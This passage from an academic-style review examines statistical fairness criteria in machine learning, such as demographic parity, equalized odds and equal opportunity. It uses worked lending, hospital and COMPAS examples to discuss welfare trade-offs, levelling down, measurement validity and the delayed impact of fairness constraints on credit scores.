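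When the assumption is correct, the constraint never hurts the worse-off group. The bank's profit from each group is highest at the welfare level that the unconstrained policy would give it, and falls as welfare moves away from that level in either direction. The most profitable common level therefore lies between the two groups' unconstrained levels, so the worse-off group's welfare rises and the other's falls. In this model, demographic parity cannot lower the approval rate of the group that had fewer approvals. Hu and Chen's classifier does not guarantee this, because it must use one straight boundary and an approximate constraint.

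An incorrect assumption can reverse the result. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, scaled up here to 84 applicants per group, a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds. In group A, 28 people are certain to repay and 56 are certain to default. In group B, 56 people have a 75% chance of repaying and 28 have a 25% chance.

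| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans under the unconstrained policy | 28 | 56 |
| Would repay | 28 | 49 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 28 | 42 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 86% |
| Loans under equal opportunity | 24 | 56 |

Everyone in the example values a loan equally, so group A, which gets half as many loans as group B, is worse off. But the regulator requires equal opportunity, which compares the share of good borrowers who get loans, and that share is higher in group A. The bank could comply by lending to the 28 riskiest people in group B, at a loss of 35. Instead, it turns away four people in group A who would have repaid, which costs it only 4 and leaves the disadvantaged group with even fewer loans.

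Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a fairness constraint cannot make the disadvantaged group worse off if the regulator's assumed utilities and people's real ones agree on which group is disadvantaged. This condition is mild, but the proof also assumes that a loan does not lower an applicant's expected welfare, given what the bank can observe about them. They say this assumption can be relaxed. Yet if default does serious harm, extra loans to risky borrowers can make the disadvantaged group worse off even when the regulator has identified it correctly.

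### A designer who cares about fairness and rejects equalized odds

Suppose you had to choose a policy without knowing which group you would belong to. If you disliked the risk of ending up in the worse-treated group, you would prefer policies that treated the groups about equally well. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, use this thought experiment to define a designer who maximises

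Σ p_g φ(U_g)

where p_g is the share of the population in group g and U_g is the group's average utility. The more φ curves downwards, the more the designer dislikes inequality between groups.

In Liang and Lu's example, a hospital decides whom to treat and knows only each patient's group. Suppose 80% of group 1 need treatment and 80% of group 0 do not, and a patient's utility is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The hospital treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which gives both groups an average utility of 0.8. Equalized odds rules this out, because the hospital can only satisfy it by treating both groups at the same rate. If the hospital treats everyone, group 1's average stays at 0.8 but group 0's falls to 0.2.

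The table compares how three designers value each outcome. A designer's value for an outcome is the level of utility that, if both groups had it, the designer would find as good as that outcome.

| Designer | Treat only group 1 | Treat everyone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to inequality (φ is a straight line) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dislikes inequality (φ is a square root) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
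| Cares only about the worse-off group | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The designer who cares most about fairness between groups loses the most from equalized odds, but this depends on which policy the hospital adopts. If it treated a random half of each group, both groups would have a utility of 0.5 and all three designers would lose 0.3.

A defender of equalized odds would also object to the example because the designer's preferred policy never treats the 20% of group 0 who are ill, and equal group averages conceal this. Equalized odds would give them the same chance of treatment as ill patients in group 1, but the hospital has so little information that it can only do this by also treating healthy people in group 0 or turning away more of the ill in group 1.

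Liang and Lu prove that the conflict is general. For any welfare designer of the kind they model, and for demographic parity, equalized odds or either half of equalized odds, there is some population in which that designer and one constrained by the criterion choose differently. The theorem requires that the best decision differ from person to person, so it does not cover a loan that everyone wants. It is compatible with the hidden weights that Rolf and colleagues found, because those weights reproduce a constraint in one population and would be different in another. Liang and Lu conclude that the constraints need some justification other than welfare, not that they are misguided. The view that a criterion states what people are owed is an attempt to give one.

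### Inequality outside the algorithm

Group averages can hide inequality within a group, and a system that treats people equally may do nothing about existing inequalities between them. Kasy and Abebe therefore argue that one should ask how an algorithm changes the distribution of income, jail time or whatever else matters to people. They compare three scenarios for COMPAS risk scores, counting a score above four as high-risk. The first scenario lowers every black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by the same amount. The second keeps the actual scores, and the third predicts reoffending perfectly.

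| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk defendants who reoffend, black / white | 67% / 55% | 64% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Share rated high-risk, black / white | 49% / 47% | 59% / 35% | 52% / 40% |
| Average days in jail, black / white | 49 / 37 | 53 / 29 | 66 / 43 |
| Spread of the middle half of jail times | 24 days | 25 days | 60 days |

Predictive value becomes more equal from left to right, while the racial gap in average jail time grows from about 12 days to 23. All of that growth occurs between the first and second scenarios. Perfect prediction leaves the gap almost unchanged but more than doubles the spread of jail times, partly because that scenario gives everyone either the highest score or the lowest. The estimates also rely on what Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption, that among defendants with the same recorded features the scores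 are as good as random. Even so, the comparison is a reason to doubt that equal predictive value is a good stand-in for welfare. It is more favourable to demographic parity, since the adjusted scores come closest to parity and also have the smallest racial gap in jail time.

Kasy and Abebe are also concerned with power. They suggest that the weights implied by a system's decisions are one measure of how much social power different people have. They also ask who chooses the system's objective, a choice that a parity constraint leaves to the bank.

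### Whether a welfare function is any better

A welfare function is also a proxy that someone has to choose. According to Kasy and Abebe, before an audit can begin, someone has to decide which outcome matters, how to measure welfare or inequality, and whose welfare to include. Each of these decisions can go wrong in the same way as the choice of a fairness criterion.

Rolf and colleagues' experiments illustrate the risk. In one, they balance engagement against quality for 39,817 YouTube videos, scoring quality as 0.95 minus a model's estimate of the probability that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy that maximises engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raises average quality by 1.1%, but a misleading advertisement could score very well on this measure. In another, they choose which abalone (a kind of shellfish) to harvest, and count taking older ones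 as better for the ecosystem. With only 16 training examples, the model predicted welfare so poorly that giving its predictions any weight reduced welfare, though with 33 examples the predictions were already useful.

Equalising welfare between groups can be a bad goal even when welfare is measured accurately. Wilms and Heitz show that for some utilities, the best trade-offs between the institution's goals and fairness involve preferring people who are less likely to succeed. If default hurts borrowers, for example, a bank could narrow a welfare gap by lending to people in the better-off group B who will probably default, which lowers that group's average welfare. A designer who maximised the welfare of the worse-off group would have no reason to do this.

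Cousins (2021) raises a more technical problem in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*. Machine learning systems usually minimise a loss, such as the number of errors, and there is no neutral way to turn a loss into a utility. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 10% and 40% for two groups, and another has 28% for both. Two measures that both penalise inequality can rank these classifiers differently, even though they use the same data. The second classifier has the lower root mean square of the error rates (28% against 29.2%), but the first has the higher geometric mean of the accuracy rates (73.5% against 72%).

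Cousins measures harm directly, with a quantity called malfare, and uses the standard axioms of welfare economics to narrow down the acceptable ways of combining harm across groups. Losses then do not need to be converted into utilities, but the designer must still decide which losses to count. A simple count of errors, for example, treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad.

Defenders of the welfare approach reply more broadly that a constraint already implies welfare weights, and that it is better to state them openly. Hu and Chen point out that economists have used surveys, experiments and existing tax policies to study what weights people find fair, so the implied weights can be compared with those. This is a good reply to anyone who adopted parity to help group A. But someone who thinks the bank owes applicants parity can answer that the weights describe the bank's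 decisions without giving the reason for them.

Some welfare judgements require very little information. Rejecting a policy that makes both groups worse off requires knowing what is good for each group, but not weighing one against the other. Ben-Porat and colleagues' theorem requires the regulator to know only which group is worse off. They calculate that if the assumed utilities are within a factor of two of the real ones, the regulator will identify the right group whenever one group's assumed welfare is less than a quarter of the other's. Kasy and Abebe suggest that auditors report effects at each percentile of the distribution instead of reducing them to one number.

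These methods can rule out some bad policies, but they often leave several reasonable ones. If one policy gives group A ten more loans and another gives it eight more with half as many defaults, the regulator still has to decide how bad a default is.

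## The view that a fairness criterion is a useful measure but a poor target

A regulator can check whether a bank turns down more people from one group than from another, and ask why, even if the regulator can't decide how bad a default is. Weerts and colleagues accept that fairness criteria can be useful in this way, but they object when a developer turns a criterion into a constraint.

A developer who optimises an algorithm for equal rates across groups assumes that those rates will remain a good sign of fair treatment, which would be an exception to Goodhart's law. Weerts and colleagues think this assumption often fails. Equal rates amount to a fair distribution only under particular assumptions about why the groups differ and how the decisions affect people. The algorithm has no information about either. It equalises the rates in whatever way loses the least accuracy, which may not be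 what the developer intended.

### Adding utility to the scheme

Weerts and colleagues add a stage called utility to Hertweck and colleagues' scheme. Utility is the benefit or harm that a decision brings. They use this stage to ask what should be equal between the groups, and do not propose maximising total utility.

If all the applicants for a job are qualified, anyone who gets an interview benefits, so interview rates are a reasonable guide to who benefits. But loans and treatments can harm the people who get them, so groups that receive them at equal rates can benefit very unequally.

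The same decision can also matter more to one person than to another. An interview is worth more to someone who is unemployed, and a needless treatment does more damage to someone in poor health. If unemployment or poor health is more common in one group, making the same decisions for both groups will benefit or harm one more than the other.

Equalized odds accounts for whether decisions are correct, but it does not guarantee equal utility either. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of each group, and a false positive is as harmful as a false negative. If all mistakes in group A are false positives and all mistakes in group B are false negatives, both groups suffer the same average harm, yet the classifier violates equalized odds.

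### Separate thresholds

Weerts and colleagues test their argument on Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method, which leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. Sometimes these thresholds do what the designer wants. Suppose managers underrate everyone in group A by about ten points, and a company trains a hiring model on their appraisals. Lowering group A's threshold by ten points would then hold both groups to the same real standard. A single threshold would hold group A to a higher standard, even though separate thresholds are the ones commonly criticised for treating groups differently in this way.

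Separate thresholds work much less well when the data don't show which members of group A the model has underrated. Suppose 20 in every 100 people in each group have a disease, but people in group A more often have no symptoms. A test with no false alarms finds 18 of the 20 in group B but only 8 of the 20 in group A. To treat both groups at the same rate, doctors must pick ten more people from the remaining 92 in group A. Twelve of those 92 are ill, but nothing shows which, so on average the doctors will pick about one person who is ill and nine who are healthy and will be harmed by the treatment.

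### Two ROC curves that do not cross

Equalized odds is harder to reach because two rates have to match at once. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows which pairs of rates a score can achieve for one group. Each threshold gives a point on the curve, with the false positive rate on the x-axis and the true positive rate on the y-axis. As the threshold falls, the point moves from (0, 0), where nobody gets a positive decision, to (1, 1), where everybody does. The better the score separates the two kinds of people, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

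Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Where the groups' ROC curves cross, one threshold per group achieves this, though the crossing may be a poor compromise between false positives and false negatives. If one curve lies entirely below the other, they meet only at the two ends, where everyone gets the same decision regardless of score.

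Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising. If an institution picks one of two thresholds at random for each person, it can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points on the curve, and therefore any point between the curve and the diagonal, which represents guessing. The only points both groups can reach are those under both curves. No threshold can raise the lower curve, so the better-served group's performance has to drop to it. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) notes that a model post-processed for equalized odds performs no better than the original model does for its weakest group, and often worse.

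In this invented example, a hospital scores patients from 1 to 4 for their risk of a disease. Each group has 100 patients who will develop it and 100 who will stay healthy. The hospital has enough treatment for everyone and considers a missed case twice as bad as a needless treatment.

| Score | Group A: will fall ill / stay healthy | Group B: will fall ill / stay healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 / 5 | 60 / 5 |
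| 3 | 40 / 20 | 30 / 5 |
| 2 | 15 / 35 | 10 / 35 |
| 1 | 5 / 40 | 0 / 55 |

With no constraint, the hospital does best by treating everyone with a 3 or a 4. The least harmful way to satisfy equalized odds is to leave group A's decisions alone and change group B's. The hospital still treats everyone in group B with a 4 and nobody with a 1, but it tosses a coin for each patient with a 2 or a 3. On average, this gives:

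| | Group A, before and after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, of 100 who will fall ill | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Treated, of 100 who will stay healthy | 25 | 10 | 25 |

In group B, 10 more people miss a treatment they need and 15 more get one they don't need, while nobody in group A is better off.

Deciding by coin is itself a problem. Weerts and colleagues point out that people expect reasons for a serious decision, that two identical patients can get different answers, and that randomising makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Hardt and colleagues randomise only between two thresholds, but these can be any distance apart, so the coin can affect more than borderline cases. In the example, 80 of group B's 200 patients fall between the thresholds, including 35 with a score of 3, of whom 30 will fall ill.

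The argument would change if places were scarce. If a company can hold only 50 interviews, each applicant it wrongly rejects from group B leaves a place for someone in group A, who may have a claim to it because of past injustice. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the losses that scarcity forces on a group from those caused only by the method of enforcing equality. The hospital's losses are caused only by the method.

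### Levelling down

Philosophers call this levelling down. The groups become equal because the better-off group loses, while the other gains nothing. Derek Parfit and others used levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, the hospital's new policy is good in one way, although it helps nobody. Most egalitarians reply that they also value people's welfare, so they can reject the policy overall.

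Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers of fair machine learning have become strict egalitarians without meaning to. A fairness criterion requires equal rates but does not set their level, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Accuracy falls least when the system changes the decisions it is least sure about, and both groups have some of these. Suppose a cancer screening system detects 60% of cases in group A and 80% in group B. Bringing both groups to about 70% will usually reduce accuracy less than raising group A to 80%. Missing more cancers in group B does not help group A, whose detection rate could have risen anyway.

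Mittelstadt and colleagues also call this levelling down, because group B's loss was not needed for group A's gain. They found the pattern when they ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular software toolkit, on the Adult census data with a more flexible model. Under each of three constraints, the rate rose for the group that had been behind and fell for the other. This objection is weaker than the philosophers', since one group does gain.

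Evidence for the stricter kind, where nobody gains, varies with the data and the method. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for image recognition narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. None of those methods used fresh data to estimate error rates, so the models may simply have become worse.

The results differ for tables of personal records. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried eight methods on 32 prediction tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk. Selection rates for the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 64% of the 256 combinations of method and task and fell in 3%, while those for the advantaged group fell in 52%. Most of these methods therefore moved favourable decisions from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one.

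Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, looked at accuracy instead, using US census data and groups defined by both race and sex. Choosing thresholds for equalized odds lowered both overall and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Some of this loss arose because the method maximised balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative outcomes equal weight however common each is. Balanced accuracy itself fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst group. An auditor who refused to give up more than one point of accuracy would have rejected more than 98% of the cases in which the method narrowed a gap.

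These results are compatible, because a group can get more favourable decisions while the decisions become less reliable. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Hardt and colleagues' method raised the disadvantaged group's average true positive rate by 2.5 points and its false positive rate by 5.7. More favourable decisions are a gain if everyone wants them, but perhaps not if they are loans that some people can't repay. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) also found levelling down outside the laboratory, in tests of real advertisements.

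### Floors instead of equality

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a floor, such as a minimum detection rate for every group. On the Adult data, they used a floor to raise women's rate of positive decisions to the men's level without lowering the men's rate. *OxonFair* (2024), another toolkit, has an option to enforce this kind of levelling up. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), however, a rule requiring equal shares of each group to be above a threshold still allows levelling down, because an institution can satisfy it by lowering the share in every group.

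A floor is still a target and can be set badly. If the hospital had to detect 90% of cases in each group, it could keep its treatment of group B unchanged and treat two-thirds of the group A patients with a score of 2. It would then treat ten more people who will fall ill and about 23 more who won't. Since the hospital counts a missed case as twice as bad as a needless treatment, this would do slightly more harm than good. A regulator who considered a missed case three times as bad would support the same floor.

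*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal expected utility with a baseline for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. In the hospital, no policy could satisfy both conditions. The scores for group A are too poor to raise it to group B's level, and the baseline would prevent lowering group B, so the hospital would need a better test for group A.

### Whether the criterion measures fairness

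The argument so far assumes that a fairness criterion is a good measure before anyone optimises it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, question this assumption using construct validity, a concept from the social sciences. Researchers can't observe socioeconomic status directly, for example, so they infer it from things like income and education. They call what they want to measure a construct, and the construct validity of their measurements is the degree to which those measurements capture the construct and are useful.

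Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as a construct and divide construct validity into seven aspects:

| Aspect | What to ask of a measurement |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measurements of the same construct? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other constructs? |
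| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that did not go into it? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

Consequential validity is the type of validity closest to Goodhart's law. Many US school districts have rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores and used the ratings to decide whom to keep. This encouraged teachers to teach to the test. A measurement can therefore be valid for one use and not for another, which supports the distinction between using a fairness criterion as a metric and using it as a constraint.

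Content validity is a problem even when a fairness criterion is used only as a measure. Statistical criteria describe the output of a single system and leave out the history and institutions around it. Jacobs and Wallach think such criteria might capture at most one or two of the four conceptions of equal opportunity that the philosopher Richard Arneson describes. They also argue that better statistics could not have settled the COMPAS dispute, because the two sides had different ideas of fairness. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) raises similar concerns about newer systems, where different metrics for the same bias can give contradictory results.

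This weakens the claim that a criterion is a useful measure, but more when the gap between groups is small than when it is large. A large gap is a reason to look for a cause, even if the criterion covers only part of what fairness means. A small gap is poor evidence that a system is fair, because the system may be unfair in a way the criterion doesn't measure.

### A wider frame than the decision

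A fairness criterion leaves out what happens before and after the decision. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that technical fixes can be ineffective or even dangerous when their designers ignore the social setting in which they are used. They describe five such mistakes. The most relevant here is the framing trap, the failure to model the entire system over which someone wants to enforce fairness.

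Suppose a company's screening software satisfies demographic parity by selecting 20% of the applicants in each group for an interview. If the interviewers then hire half of the candidates from group B but only a quarter of those from group A, the company hires 10% of group B's applicants and 5% of group A's. A constraint on the software cannot fix this gap, but comparing final hiring rates would reveal it.

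A statistical fairness criterion also cannot show what causes a gap between groups. Hardt and colleagues prove this for their own criterion by constructing two situations. In one, the most accurate score uses a relevant record and the applicant's race or a proxy for it. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which fully determines the chance of repaying and differs by race. The first looks like racial profiling and the second does not, at least not directly. Yet the statistics linking race, repayment and score are identical in both, so no test based only on these three can distinguish them.

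### What using a metric only for diagnosis would require

One objection to this view is that a metric nobody has to meet changes nothing. Hardt and colleagues make a version of this argument, saying that equalized odds moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the institution, which then has a reason to collect better data. The hospital example shows how this could work. If each needless treatment counts as one unit of harm and each missed case as two, then with no constraint, making the scores for group A as good as those for group B would reduce total harm by 35 units. Under equalized odds, the same improvement would reduce it by 70, because decisions would improve for both groups.

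Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for something similar when they consider levelling down as a form of protest. Benton County in Oregon once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled a dispute over same-sex marriage, and supporters of same-sex couples welcomed this as a temporary tactic. Developers could likewise hold back a model's performance for the advantaged group until the model works for everyone. The incentive to improve the model is strongest when the institution bears the loss, as a bank does when it forgoes profit. In the hospital, group B's patients bear the loss, which achieves nothing if no better test exists.

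If regulators want diagnosis to achieve as much, they need to require more than a published number. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that developers normally report only the gap between groups, which hides whether a smaller gap came from one group's gain or the other's loss. An audit should therefore give each group's rates before and after any change. Tomar proposes nine disclosures, including which combination of race and sex fares worst and how much the results vary by chance. When he repeated an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, the recommended method changed in 54% of comparisons. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires published audits of hiring tools to report selection ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and the number of people whose group is unknown.

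Someone also has to investigate the cause of a gap and have the power to act on it, for example by correcting biased appraisals or paying for more screening. Software developers usually lack that power, and Weerts and colleagues doubt that developers have the moral authority to decide which distribution is just.

It is hard to put pressure on the institution without turning the metric back into a target. If a regulator fined the hospital according to the size of the gap, the hospital could easily avoid the fine by tossing coins for group B. The regulator could instead require the hospital to explain the gap and improve its test for group A, but this is harder to enforce, because the hospital can always say that it is still working on the test. A deadline for withdrawing the score would prevent such delays, but even the worse version finds 80 of the 100 people in group A who will fall ill.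 Withdrawing the score would hurt both groups unless doctors could do as well without it.

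## Whether enforcing a criterion can harm the protected group after one round

In a model by Liu and colleagues, a bank that satisfies a fairness criterion can lower the protected group's average credit score with a single round of loans. When a borrower defaults, her credit score falls and the next lender is more likely to turn her away. The effect of a decision on a group's later situation is called its delayed impact. Liu and colleagues modelled it because people tend to assume, without much argument, that a criterion meant to protect a group will leave it better off.

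### How a loan changes a credit score

The model describes each group by its distribution of scores. For group A, π_A(x) is the share of people with score x. As before, ρ(x) is the probability that someone with that score repays, and u(x) is the bank's expected return on the loan. Liu and colleagues add a formula of the same shape for the borrower:

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Here Δ(x) is the expected change in the borrower's credit score, c₊ is the number of points repayment adds, and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default. In the simulation, repayment adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150. A loan then raises the expected score of anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Someone with a 70% chance gains 7.5 points on average, while someone with a 40% chance loses 60. People the bank turns away keep their current score.

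If the bank approves a share τ_A(x) of the people in group A with score x, the group's average score changes by

Δμ_A = Σ π_A(x) τ_A(x) Δ(x)

A policy does active harm to group A if this number is negative. It does relative harm if the number is lower than it would be under the unconstrained policy, even if it is still positive.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the same equations could describe a college choosing students, some of whom will fail, though they acknowledge that one number may not be enough to represent a student.

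### The outcome curve

The outcome curve plots group A's average change in score against its selection rate. A single curve is enough because, for a given number of loans, both the bank's profit and the group's average score are highest when the loans go to the people with the highest scores. Any harm in the model therefore comes from lending to too many or too few people in group A. The model rules out a problem that worried Hardt and colleagues, that a bank under demographic parity might choose its borrowers in group A carelessly.

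To see the shape of the curve, take a bank that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, and 100 people in each group:

| Chance of repaying | People in A | People in B | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected score change per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 | 60 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 20 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 40% | 65 | 20 | −2.0 | −60.0 |

The first 15 loans in group A raise the group's average score by 7.9 points. The next 20 bring the total gain to its peak of 9.4 points. After that, each extra loan lowers the average by 0.6 points. If the bank lends to more than about 38% of the group, the gain is smaller than after the first 15 loans. If it lends to more than about 51%, the average ends up lower than before any loans.

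The slope of the curve at any point is the expected score change of the next person who would get a loan. The bank lends to applicants with the highest scores first. If people with higher scores gain at least as much from a loan as people with lower ones, the slope can only stay the same or fall as the bank lends to more people. The curve is therefore concave, with a single peak or flat top. The assumption may fail for people at the very top of the scale, who have little room to gain points, but they are far from the bank's threshold.

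### Why an unconstrained bank does no active harm

The bank in the example breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, while a borrower's expected score rises if her chance is above 67%. Every loan that the bank wants to make is therefore also good for the borrower's expected score, so the unconstrained policy cannot lower group A's average. Liu and colleagues prove this for any bank that is more cautious than its borrowers need to be, in the sense that

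u(x) > 0 implies Δ(x) > 0

With the formulas above, this means that the bank's loss on a default divided by its profit on a repaid loan must be greater than the points a borrower loses by defaulting divided by the points she gains by repaying. In the example, these ratios are 4 and 2.

They defend the assumption on the grounds that a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only the interest. This is plausible for ordinary loans and less so for very expensive ones. A lender that earned as much on a repaid loan as it lost on a default would break even on borrowers with a 50% chance of repaying. It would therefore lend to people with a 60% chance, whose scores would fall by 15 points on average, so it would cause active harm even without a fairness criterion.

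An unconstrained bank also lends to fewer people in group A than would be best for the group. The 20 people with a 70% chance of repaying would gain from a loan on average, but the bank would lose money on them. A fairness criterion that moderately raised group A's selection rate would therefore help the group, and Liu and colleagues show that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can do this.

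### How parity leads to too many loans

Suppose group A makes up 18% of the bank's applicants and demographic parity requires the bank to select both groups at the same rate. The bank chooses the rate that earns it the most. Above 35%, the next applicant selected from group A has only a 40% chance of repaying, while the next from group B still has a 90% chance. For every 100 applicants, raising the rate by one percentage point adds 0.18 loans in group A, which lose 0.36 in total, and 0.82 loans in group B, which earn 0.41. Because the gain exceeds the loss, the bank keeps raising the rate to 60%, where it runs out of good borrowers in group B.

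Group A now gets 60 loans per 100 people instead of 15. About 37 or 38 of the borrowers repay and gain 75 points each, and the other 22 or 23 default and lose 150. The group's average score falls by 5.6 points.

If group A makes up 30% of applicants, the same step would lose 0.60 in group A and earn only 0.35 in group B, so the bank stops at 35%. This happens to be the best rate for group A's average score. The bank's decision changes when group A makes up 20% of applicants.

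| Policy | Loans per 100 in A | Loans per 100 in B | Average change in A | Average change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 15 | 60 | +7.9 | +31.5 |
| Demographic parity, A is 18% of applicants | 60 | 60 | −5.6 | +31.5 |
| Demographic parity, A is 30% of applicants | 35 | 35 | +9.4 | +18.4 |
| Equal opportunity, A is 18% or 30% of applicants | 35 | 43 | +9.4 | +22.8 |
| Equal opportunity, A is 12% of applicants | 61 | 60 | −6.4 | +31.5 |

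Liu and colleagues prove the general version. If lending to group A at the rate the unconstrained bank uses for group B would lower group A's average score, then demographic parity does active harm whenever group A is a small enough share of the applicants. The smaller group A is, the less its defaults matter to the bank compared with the profitable loans the bank would have to give up in group B. So the same rule could help group A at a bank where many applicants belong to it and harm the group at a bank where few do.

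The bank could have satisfied demographic parity without harming anyone. With group A at 18%, lending to 35% of each group would have raised group A's average by 9.4 points and earned the bank 13.9 per 100 applicants. Group A was harmed because the bank chose the more profitable rate of 60%, which earned 15.2. That choice also widened the gap between the groups' average changes from about 24 points under the unconstrained policy to 37.

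A stricter rule also doesn't always help group A more. Suppose the bank in the example pays a fine for unequal rates instead of having to equalise them. With group A at 18%, a fine of 0.2 per 100 applicants for each percentage point of difference would make the bank lend to the 20 people with a 70% chance of repaying, but not to anyone with a 40% chance. The bank would not cut lending to group B. Group A would gain 9.4 points and group B would keep its 31.5. Any fine above 0.36 would make the bank equalise the rates, which would lower group A's average by 5.6.

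### Equal opportunity can err in both directions

Equal opportunity does better than parity in the example when group A is 18% of applicants. The bank stops at 35 loans in group A, which reach 51% of the people there who would repay. To raise that share by one point in both groups, the bank would have to lend to people in group A with a 40% chance of repaying. It would lose 0.48 per 100 applicants on those loans and earn only 0.35 in group B.

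This protection also depends on the size of group A. When group A makes up less than about 14% of applicants, the bank's gains in group B outweigh its losses in group A. The bank then lends to 61% of group A, one percentage point more than under parity, and the group's average score falls by 6.4 points.

Liu and colleagues give one set of conditions under which equal opportunity is safer than parity. Group A's scores must have the same distribution as the other group's, but shifted lower. The chance of repaying must rise linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in group A with an above-average score must raise the group's average score. Under these conditions, equal opportunity helps group A whenever parity does, and for some sizes of group A it helps while parity harms. The paper also gives cases outside these conditions where parity helps and equal opportunity harms, so neither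 criterion is better in general.

Unlike parity, equal opportunity can reduce lending to a group that was already getting fewer loans than the other, as it did when Ben-Porat and colleagues' bank turned away four reliable applicants. To see how this affects credit scores, suppose that 30 of 100 people in group A have a 90% chance of repaying and 70 have a 10% chance. In group B, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 70% chance. A bank with no fairness constraint lends to 30 people in group A and 50 in group B, but its loans reach 79% of the people who would repay in group A and only 56% in group B.

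To equalise these figures, the bank cuts its loans in group A from 30 to about 21, and the group's average gain falls from 15.8 points to 11.2. This is relative harm, since the group's average still rises. It happens when group A is very unequal, with its good borrowers concentrated at the top. Liu and colleagues show that it can happen even if group B has more people above every possible threshold.

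### If the bank underestimates group A

The analysis so far assumes that the bank knows everyone's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that underestimates the scores of people in group A. Under any policy, it lends to fewer of them than it would with accurate scores. The unconstrained policy therefore stops even further short of the peak of the outcome curve, and lending under a fairness criterion is less likely to go past it.

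In the example, suppose the 20 people in group A whom the bank rates at 70% really have a 90% chance of repaying, and the 65 whom it rates at 40% really have a 60% chance. The bank makes the same decisions as before, so parity with group A at 18% still means 60 loans to the group. These loans now raise the group's average score by 14.6 points, while the unconstrained policy raises it by 7.9. If a regulator had good evidence that a scoring system was biased against group A in this way, demographic parity would be much easier to defend as a means of helping the group.

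The data in the simulation do not show this kind of bias against black borrowers. They come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which found that black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other people with similar scores. This remained true after the researchers accounted for other personal characteristics and an estimate of income. But they had no data on differences in employment experience. Black borrowers also appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans, which may have made those loans harder to repay.

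Recent immigrants fit the argument better, because they repaid more reliably than their scores predicted. Their short credit histories in the United States apparently made them look like young borrowers, who default more often.

It is also unclear how long the advantage would last. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) uses a different model, in which misjudging the groups to different degrees almost always prevents fair policies from making them converge.

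### The simulation on credit records

The Federal Reserve's sample covers 301,536 people. Its researchers obtained the sample's credit records for June 2003, with an update from December 2004, from the credit bureau TransUnion and matched them with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. Liu and colleagues used the credit scores of black people and non-Hispanic white people. The scores run from 300 to 850. Liu and colleagues call them FICO scores, but they are TransUnion's own TransRisk scores.

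Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of repaying at each score, separately for each race. They counted a person as defaulting if that person was at least 90 days late on any debt over the following 18 to 24 months. They set the black share of the population at 18% and the score changes at +75 for repaying and −150 for defaulting, then worked out which loans a bank would make under each policy.

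The result depended on how much a default cost the bank. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity and the unconstrained policy had similar effects, and neither lowered that average. When the bank lost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it.

A bank with a ratio of 10 needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it turns away many people whom a loan would help. Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness criteria may do more good in such cases, because the unconstrained bank's lending is further from what is best for the group. To predict the effect of parity, a regulator would therefore need to know how profitable the bank's loans were.

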